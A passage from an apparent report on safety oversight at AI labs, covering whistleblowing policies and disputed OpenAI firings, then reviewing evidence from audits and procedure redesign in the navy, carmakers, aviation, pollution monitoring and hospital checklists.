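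Anthropic has since added more ways to report violations and let employees ask informally whether something might be one. The informal option is useful because people who are unsure about a rule may be reluctant to accuse anyone of breaking it. Under the current policy, staff must be able to take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they must also be able to take it to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect people who report from retaliation and tell the board promptly about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public but does not have to.

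A written policy does not show that people trust the reporting channel. AIWI wants companies to track how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. It hopes Anthropic will publish such figures. They would help outsiders interpret a low number of reports, though most of them would still leave out people who were too frightened to report.

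AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to explain why employees might hesitate to report. About 75 per cent of whistleblowers in successful cases had first reported internally, but people who had done so made up 95 per cent of the documented retaliation cases. The figures suggest that anonymity is worth having, but they do not establish that internal reporting is more dangerous, because an employer can retaliate only against someone it knows or suspects has reported.

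A company can also have a good policy but a poor record. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. But its reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies.

That judgement came before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

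The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

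OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may legitimately restrict what staff share even with an approved investigator, and it may be unable to explain a breach without revealing more. But a broad rule about sensitive information could be used to punish almost any unwelcome disclosure. Neither account connects the dismissals to a launch date.

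The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was right. The researchers wrote that they feared the way their firing was communicated had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may share less with outside evaluators or keep quiet altogether. If OpenAI recorded fewer internal complaints after October, it would be hard to know whether its practices had improved or its staff had become more cautious.

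David Robinson's resignation became public at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care. He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

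OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week before the essay appeared, which is evidence that a safety concern could still stop a launch. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the resignation and the three dismissals.

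Robinson's account is valuable because he saw the reporting process at many launches. But his main complaint was about culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI relies on trial and error: it releases models, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson objected that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI can answer that real use reveals problems that no test would find. This disagreement is not about compliance, so counting departures from the written procedure would not settle it.

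To estimate how many departures from the procedure itself go unreported by staff, a lab can search for them in a second way. Suppose employees report six departures from one launch, and reviewers who have not seen those reports find ten in the test logs. If three appear on both lists, the reviewers have found half of what the employees reported. If they also found half of all the departures, there were about 20 in total, of which about seven are on neither list. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. It will be too low if both tend to find the same obvious departures and miss the same hidden ones, such as a test that left no log and nobody felt able to mention.

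## What audits have achieved in other organisations under time pressure

Reviewers who search test logs without relying on staff reports are doing a small audit. The armed forces, manufacturers and airlines have used much larger audits for decades, often under pressure to keep to a schedule. Some of these uncovered problems that nobody had reported, while others missed serious problems or found them but led to no change.

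### Ships that sailed with expired certifications

In 2017 two U.S. Navy ships based in Japan were in fatal collisions. Seven sailors died in June when the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, and ten more died in August when the USS John S. McCain hit a merchant vessel near Singapore. The Navy certifies its crews in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. gCaptain's *Over a Third of U.S. Navy Ships in Pacific Lack Training Certification* describes a certification as a measure of whether a ship and its crew are well trained and ready. Certifications expire, so crews have to keep finding time to renew them.

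The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in September 2017 that 37 per cent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June. The figure had been 7 per cent in January 2015, according to WTKR's *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records* (2017). Navy Times' *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (2017) reports that more than two-thirds of the lapsed certifications were at least five months out of date. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications and the McCain six of ten, and that the Navy objected to these findings.

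The crews had fallen behind because the ships' schedules included no training time. CNN (2017) reported that they trained at sea or in the short gaps between voyages. The Navy most often attributed expired certifications to the operational schedule, according to TMJ4's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet*.

GAO, which could recommend changes but not keep ships in port, had pointed out the missing training time in May 2015, two years before the collisions. The Navy planned to add the time but had not done so by September 2017, and the share of expired certifications rose fivefold in the meantime.

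The Navy also used a form of waiver called the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019) reports that many ships sailed under these plans, which allowed them to operate without the equipment and training that the Navy's instructions required. A commander could therefore complete the required paperwork and send out a ship that was unprepared.

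Admiral Richardson, the head of the Navy, said that demand for certified ships had exceeded supply. He said the Navy had routinely given these ships urgent work without understanding the growing risk (Professional Mariner, *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*). A separate review found that sailors began to accept errors and near-misses as resources ran down (AFBA, *Navy secretary calls for readiness review*).

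The certification figures are good evidence that training lapsed because of the schedule, but weaker evidence that the lapses caused the collisions. Eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired seamanship certifications, and most of them had no collisions. The Fitzgerald and the McCain had worse records than the average ship in the Pacific, but two ships are too few to establish a pattern.

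### Falsified safety tests at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, ran safety tests on its own vehicles and used the results to apply for certification. In April 2023 it admitted rigging side-collision tests on models totalling 88,000 vehicles. It then commissioned an independent committee, chaired by a former judge. One member had been a senior road-safety official at the transport ministry, according to The Sun Daily's *Daihatsu Motor establishes third party committee to remove irregularities*.

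The committee reported in December that it had found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test. In total, 64 models were affected, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The irregularities included falsified results and manipulated data. The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014 (Fortune, 2023). Daihatsu stopped shipping all its current models, and the ministry inspected its headquarters the next day.

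The committee that investigated Daihatsu's rigged safety tests blamed "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule", according to Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023). It also found that managers lacked expertise and that the workplace was so opaque that nobody would have detected cheating. Its chairman, Makoto Kaiami, compared the workplace to a black box. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* quotes him as saying that people on site were under so much pressure to deliver good results that they could not report problems to their superiors.

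Daihatsu's arrangements therefore gave testers a strong reason to cheat and made it unlikely that anyone else would notice. Accidents would not have exposed the problem either. Toyota and Daihatsu said they knew of no accidents caused by the falsified tests, perhaps because many of the cars would have passed an honest test. A company whose products are mostly sound can falsify tests for decades without harm, but it will not know which products are faulty.

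Daihatsu commissioned the committee that investigated it, which would normally be a reason for caution about its findings, but the committee does not seem to have favoured the people who appointed it. It blamed management and the schedule more than individual employees.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised them to carry out checks the agency would otherwise have done. Boeing still paid their salaries. According to *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA*, a news report quoted on a pilots' forum, 42 FAA employees oversaw 1,500 of these Boeing employees, or about 36 each.

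When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it missed flaws in the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, as Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down, and it contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The transport department's Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the 737 MAX's MCAS software, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, according to HSToday. A compliance review would have found little wrong, as with NASA's waivers before Challenger.

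The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that the arrangement did not ensure Boeing's certifiers were adequately independent. The FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing had their own certification work to do, and the agency had no system for focusing its oversight on the riskiest areas.

It is less clear how much the schedule contributed. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee of "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff, not certifiers, in the 737 MAX programme. They also said that warnings from specialist engineers had gone unheeded during certification. The FAA was investigating undue pressure on Boeing's certifiers when the committee reported.

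The FAA's review of MCAS after the 737 MAX crashes was not fully independent of Boeing. The agency used a simulator to test how quickly pilots would react if MCAS failed, and a Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests.

### Observers in the cockpit

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Examiners already observed them on "check rides", but pilots on a check ride know that their jobs may depend on it. Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas to help design a way to observe crews without grading them, which became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA).

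In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on a scheduled flight and afterwards writes down the problems the crew faced, the mistakes they made and how they dealt with them. *Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), describes the safeguards meant to make pilots behave normally. Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and if many do, the airline should suspend the audit. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots, and every pilot gets a copy.

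Most observers are pilots from the same airline, chosen from names on both management's list and the union's. They train for about five days. Before anyone analyses the data, representatives from different parts of the airline compare the recorded errors with its written procedures and remove any that broke no procedure. This stops managers from dismissing unwelcome results as mistakes by the observers.

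Airlines seem to have kept their promise not to punish pilots for what observers saw. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined over anything seen on more than 2,200 flights. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that some crews talked in front of the observer about breaking a procedure. Those crews were probably not behaving differently for the observer, although others may still have been more careful than usual.

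By 2013 the organisation that runs most of these audits had collected more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. On 49 per cent of flights, the observer recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory or leaving out an altitude call. Observers cannot see intent, so they count an omission as deliberate if a crew repeats it several times. Pilots often thought these departures saved time. James Klinect, the organisation's chief executive, treats deliberate departures as a measure of procedural drift.

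Crews that never deliberately departed from procedure made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 for crews that did so once and 7.5 for crews that did so two or more times. The flights were about equally difficult, so harder conditions do not explain the gap. But careless crews may both skip checklists and make more mistakes, so forcing them to read the checklists might not prevent all the other errors.

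The observers also saw that drift seldom has bad consequences. An approach is "unstable" if the aircraft is too fast, descending too quickly or off course shortly before landing. About 4 per cent of flights had an unstable approach, and crews abandoned the landing in only 3 per cent of these cases. In 10 per cent they continued and landed long, short or well off the centre of the runway. In the remaining 87 per cent they continued and landed without trouble, so pilots who continue an unstable approach usually learn that it was fine.

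Averages can hide large differences inside one company. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) compared four fleets at a single airline and found that deliberate departures from procedure made up 17 per cent of errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another. The researchers thought such departures could come from a culture of disregard for rules, badly designed procedures, or most likely both.

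### What airlines did with the results

Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, trained all its pilots in managing errors, and ran a second audit, of 358 crews, in 2000. Klinect and colleagues report that approaches breaking the airline's rules for a stable approach fell by 70 per cent. *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a set of slides by Continental's manager of human factors (Gunther, 2003), reports that deliberate checklist errors also fell significantly, while unintentional ones stayed the same. This would make sense if the training persuaded pilots to use checklists but could not stop them from forgetting things.

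The audit also found problems that had not shown up in training. Pilots who routinely handled minor malfunctions well in the simulator did worse in the air. Sometimes both pilots worked on the fault and neither was flying the aircraft.

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. There was no comparison airline, and other things changed at Continental over the four years. The figures come from the airline and from people who developed or sell the audits. The origin of the 70 per cent figure is also unclear. In 1999, before Continental's second audit, Helmreich and colleagues reported a 70 per cent fall in unstable approaches at an airline they did not name. This may have been a different airline, or an earlier measurement at Continental.

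Continental's own pilots made 85 per cent of the observations in 2000, and they recorded more errors than the university's observers did. The pilots probably noticed departures from the airline's procedures that observers less familiar with those procedures would have missed. Outside auditors are not always stricter than insiders, at least when nobody faces consequences for what the auditor records.

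An audit cost an airline about $50,000 to $100,000 in 2005, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005). Getting anyone to act on the results was harder, because airlines often gave them to departments already overloaded and dealing with the latest emergency. "There's no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data," Klinect told a conference in 2013. He recommended a separate review board, made up mostly of working pilots, to take proposals to management.

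### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Unlike pilots observed in a LOSA, commercial auditors usually have a financial interest in the audit's findings, because the company they audit also hires and pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

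Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit of their emissions. An audit firm had to renew its certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants chose their own auditors. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

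The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

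Engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit at 73 per cent of plants, while the engineers found such readings at 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

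The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from changing who paid the firms and whether anyone would check their work, rather than from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which left a plant slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest report. The size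 of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They had good reasons, however, to think those readings were real.

The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot establish which of them mattered most. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. And under the old system, firms became more accurate after a surprise re-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

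### Hospitals during inspection week

An honest auditor can still get a false impression if people behave differently during the visit. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months and stay for several days. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients fared differently during these visits.

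The study used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 for patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Because hospitals do not choose the inspection date, patients in the two groups should be similar, and they were similar on the characteristics the researchers measured.

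Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If inspections caused the whole gap, they prevented about 290 deaths among these patients, with a confidence interval of about 24 to 540. The adjusted gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

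The interval only just excludes zero, so the researchers also assigned inspection dates at random 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. The real gap was larger than 99.5 per cent of the gaps from the random dates, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Miller explains in *Under Scrutiny* that infections and most other things inspectors look at did not improve. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses paid more attention because someone was watching. The improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left, so the visits had no lasting effect on care. The inspectors were also judging slightly better care than patients normally received.

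Evidence is mixed on whether accreditation brings longer-lasting improvements to hospitals. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found positive effects on patients' outcomes, five that did not, and none that was negative overall. But well-run hospitals may find it easier to become accredited, which would make accreditation look more useful than it is. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which followed hospitals over time, found no significant improvement and a possible rise in deaths. It could not explain the rise, though it considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients.

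### Which features mattered

The Gujarat study gives the strongest evidence that audit results depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, because it was randomised and separately measured what the auditors were reporting on. Daihatsu and Boeing fit the same explanation, since people who worked for the manufacturer produced the results used to check whether it met a standard. Continental's pilots, however, audited their own airline and recorded more errors than outsiders did. Independence probably matters most when auditors stand to lose something by reporting a bad result.

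Re-checking has nearly as much support, from the same experiment. Even a modest rate of re-checking can strongly deter falsification. If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings faces about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one of them will be re-checked. The re-checker also has to be independent, as Boeing's influence on the simulator tests illustrates.

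Announcing an inspection in advance does not always change its result. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen (2017) randomly assigned Danish hospitals to planned or surprise inspections and found no difference in how well they met the performance indicators. This may be because inspectors mostly examine routines, which a hospital cannot rebuild in the weeks before a planned visit. Surprise should help more where people can alter the result for a day. A Gujarat factory that knew when the auditor was coming could run its pollution filters that morning, and Duflo and colleagues kept the re-checks unannounced.

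No experiment has compared LOSA with an otherwise identical audit that could lead to punishment. The case for protecting the people under observation rests on the airlines' experience, including the willingness of some crews to break rules in front of observers. An observer who wants to know how people usually work needs them to act naturally, and threats would discourage that. Pollution fell in Gujarat when the regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity, but an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney whether or not the owner cooperates.

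The evidence on authority to stop work comes only from individual cases. GAO's warning changed little because the Navy could keep sailing. Factories in Gujarat, however, had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the study. The Navy cancelled all its Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plans in October 2017, and since then it has had to notify a four-star admiral when it operates a ship outside the surface force's rules. This makes exceptions more visible and harder to renew by habit, but an admiral who needs the ship may still let it sail. The Navy's account of the change doesn't include figures on how often that has happened.

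All this evidence comes from work that changes more slowly than AI development. Continental planned an audit about every four years, and Gujarat's soot limit was the same at the end of the experiment as at the start. Airlines also repeat the same task thousands of times. An observer who watches 50 flights has a 92 per cent chance of seeing a shortcut that crews take on one flight in 20. If a lab had six launches in a year, someone who watched them all would have only a 26 per cent chance of seeing an equally common shortcut, and the tests might have changed between the first launch and the last.

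Re-checking an audit may be easier at an AI lab than at a factory, because a snapshot of a model stays the same while emissions vary from day to day. An engineer in Gujarat whose reading differed from the auditor's could not always tell whether the auditor had lied or the pollution had changed. But the engineers usually arrived about ten days after the auditor, and an AI company could have released the model by then.

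## What redesigning procedures has achieved elsewhere

When an audit finds that people skip a step, managers have to decide whether to change the people or the step. A lab that finds its evaluators shortening a test has the same choice. Safety researchers often recommend looking at the step first, on the view that a frequent workaround points to a fault in the procedure. If only one nurse in 50 skips a check, that nurse may be careless, but if most nurses on several wards skip it, they probably share a reason that repeating the rule won't remove, such as a slow machine or a form that doesn't fit the work.

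Many people may also depart from a procedure because they share a bad incentive. Auditors in Gujarat often filed false readings when the factories they audited chose and paid them, and an easier way to measure smoke would not have made them report honestly. A common workaround suggests a shared cause, which someone still has to identify.

### Nurses who bypassed barcode checks

Some hospitals use barcodes to stop staff from giving a patient the wrong medicine. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the patient's prescriptions. If something does not match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason. Nurses can also override the system when a barcode will not scan.

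Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and helped one hospital map the ways the process could fail. A month of computer records from four of the hospitals showed that staff had overridden the system for 10.3 per cent of about 308,000 medicines and 4.2 per cent of about 142,000 patient checks.

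The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, for example by giving a medicine without scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff changed how they carried out a step. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and carts or wore them on their belts, so that they could scan a barcode without going to the patient's bed. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in a dose, and some muted alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

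The override rates do not measure how common these workarounds were. When a nurse scans a copy of a wristband attached to a doorjamb, the computer records a normal scan instead of an override.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Twelve concerned the hospital's organisation, such as staffing, training and the doses it stocked, and 11 concerned the technology. The rest came from the task, the patient or the surroundings. Most workarounds had several causes, and giving a medicine without scanning it had 19. A hospital that fixed only one cause might therefore see little change.

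### Which causes a hospital could remove

Many of the causes were ordinary faults that hospitals could fix without asking nurses to try harder. A missing or unreadable wristband was the recorded reason for about 60 per cent of the overridden patient checks, and failed equipment for about 22 per cent. Some of the machines' batteries had failed, so staff kept the machines charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner. One hospital system eventually replaced the batteries in every machine.

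Hospitals caused other faults themselves. Some barcodes would not scan because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Hospitals also stocked medicines in the wrong sizes. If a patient needed 2 milligrams of morphine and the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram syringes, the nurse had to override an overdose alarm or correct the record afterwards for each normal dose. Stocking smaller syringes would remove the need for either.

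The computer records were less helpful about medicines. In about 77 per cent of medicine overrides, staff had recorded only that the barcode would not scan, which could mean a torn label, a broken scanner or a software fault. A manager could not tell from these records alone what to repair. The researchers learned much more by watching people work.

Redesign could not remove every cause of departures from the barcode procedure. In an emergency, a nurse may reasonably give a medicine first and scan the barcode afterwards, and some patients are asleep or too agitated to be scanned. Nurses also sometimes trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading the label, and a more reliable scanner could make this more common.

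The study supports the principle well as an explanation of workarounds, but less well as a prediction of what redesign will achieve. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policy reduced several workarounds, but they do not say by how much. They did not measure harm to patients, so they could not tell which workarounds were dangerous. They also did not conclude that hospitals should give up barcodes. Over a later year, staff at four of the hospitals apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans.

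Another hospital used the study to examine its own practices. According to For The Record (2009), a magazine about health records, teams of 12 spent six weeks investigating the five groups of causes through surveys, interviews and inspections. Their findings matched those of the original study, partly because they had borrowed its categories. Before the investigation, some staff had not thought of their shortcut as a safety problem, and others believed they were already following the process correctly.

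### Catheter infections in Michigan

Intensive care patients often need a catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. A programme in Michigan picked five preventive measures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended: washing hands, covering the patient and wearing full protective clothing, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing catheters that patients no longer need.

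The checklist, which people often credit for the programme's success, was only one part of it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how each unit also set up a cart holding all the necessary supplies, so staff did not have to hunt for them. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on the carts.

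The programme also had staff stop any colleague who was not following the precautions, except in an emergency. Staff discussed daily whether each patient still needed a catheter and received regular figures on infections in their unit. At least one doctor and one nurse led the effort in each unit, with coaching and a conference call every two weeks.

Among the 103 units that supplied data, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a reduction of 66 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 50 to 77 per cent).

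The fall in the median rate from 2.7 to zero within three months is less remarkable than it looks. A typical unit had about 150 catheter-days a month, or 450 a quarter. At a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.63 infections a quarter and have about a 53 per cent chance (e^(−0.63)) of recording none. More than half of such units would therefore report zero in any quarter even though patients were still getting infections.

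The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they had started immediately. The missing figures could have exaggerated the improvement, but the result was at least as strong among the 53 units with continuous data. Infection-control specialists counted the infections, not the intensive care staff being studied. Because the units started at different times, the season or some other event is also less likely to explain the fall in infections.

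It is much harder to say which change mattered. Pronovost and colleagues did not observe staff inserting catheters, so they do not know how closely anyone followed the checklist. The units had also introduced a daily goals sheet and a programme to improve safety culture. The evidence supports the whole package, so a hospital that copied only the checklist could not expect the same result.

### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

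A surgical team using the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist stops at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, team members confirm out loud that they have completed basic steps, such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics and counting the sponges. They also introduce themselves and discuss what could go wrong.

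*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. About 56 patients died before the change and 32 after it, so the result for deaths depends on fairly few patients. The result for complications is firmer, and no single hospital accounted for it.

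Here too, the hospitals did more than hand out a checklist. Each learned of its own weaknesses and adjusted the checklist to fit its routine. Three began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56 to 83 per cent, which could explain part of the fall in infections.

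The figures for individual hospitals complicate that explanation. The researchers tracked six safety steps. At one hospital, staff were already completing all six for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The conversations may have helped, though the researchers could not measure that. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, or something else at the hospital may have changed. The overall result was the same whether or not a researcher was in the operating room, but staff could know their hospital was taking part without seeing an observer.

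### Ontario's disappointing result

A much larger test of the checklist took place in Ontario, where hospitals adopted it between June 2008 and September 2010 in response to a government plan to publish how often each used it. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 afterwards at 101 hospitals. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

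The study was large enough to detect the 43 per cent lower risk of death that three earlier before-and-after studies had together found. A reduction of that size would have brought Ontario's rate down to about 0.40 per cent. The confidence intervals around Ontario's two rates suggest a true change between none and a fall of about 0.13 percentage points. A modest benefit is still possible, but not one as large as the earlier studies reported.

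One explanation is that hospitals reported using the checklist much more than they did. They claimed to use it in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and at least 98 per cent after that. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist summarised his view under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A hospital in the Netherlands that made the checklist mandatory found that staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Ontario required no formal team training, and the public reporting gave hospitals a reason to record the checklist as done whether or not staff had completed it.

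If the checklist cut deaths by 43 per cent wherever teams used it properly, and did nothing elsewhere, proper use in roughly 20 per cent of operations would produce Ontario's fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. That is possible, but nobody measured how often teams used it properly. The Dutch hospital's results seem to support the idea, since patients had much lower odds of dying if staff completed the whole list, but this may be because teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is desperately ill. Urbach and colleagues thought this probably explained much of the higher death rate among patients whose checklists were not completed.

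The checklist may also be less effective than the early studies suggested. The eight hospitals in the first study had local leaders committed to the project, and their staff knew that researchers were watching their results. Journals are more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure. If thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve afterwards by chance, and those are the most likely to publish their results.

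Ontario also had less room for improvement. About 61 per cent of its operations were on patients who went home without being admitted, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight-hospital study. The two results on deaths are closer than they first appear, because in the four high-income hospitals of the earlier study the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant either. Complications did fall significantly in those four hospitals. Ontario's researchers may have missed an improvement in complications because they had to rely on administrative records, which are less reliable than following each patient.

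All three studies compared results before and after a change, so anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the checklist. Surgical care tends to improve over the years, which would normally make a new procedure look more effective than it is. That makes Ontario's result more disappointing and the earlier successes less certain. Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown the surgical checklist to work, although researchers could have run one by introducing the checklist at some hospitals before others.

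Poor use and a weaker checklist probably both contributed in Ontario, and the data can't separate their effects. Whichever mattered more, a new checklist accomplishes little if staff can complete it without doing the work, and self-reported compliance rates can't show whether this is happening.

### Removing rules that do no work

Checklists add steps, but other organisations have tried removing steps. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarise three ways Rae's group thought clutter builds up. Organisations duplicate activities that serve the same function. They apply rules to people who do not face the risk, such as an office worker who must follow the same protocol as a worker on a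 dangerous site. They also specify simple precautions in so much detail that the precautions become a burden.

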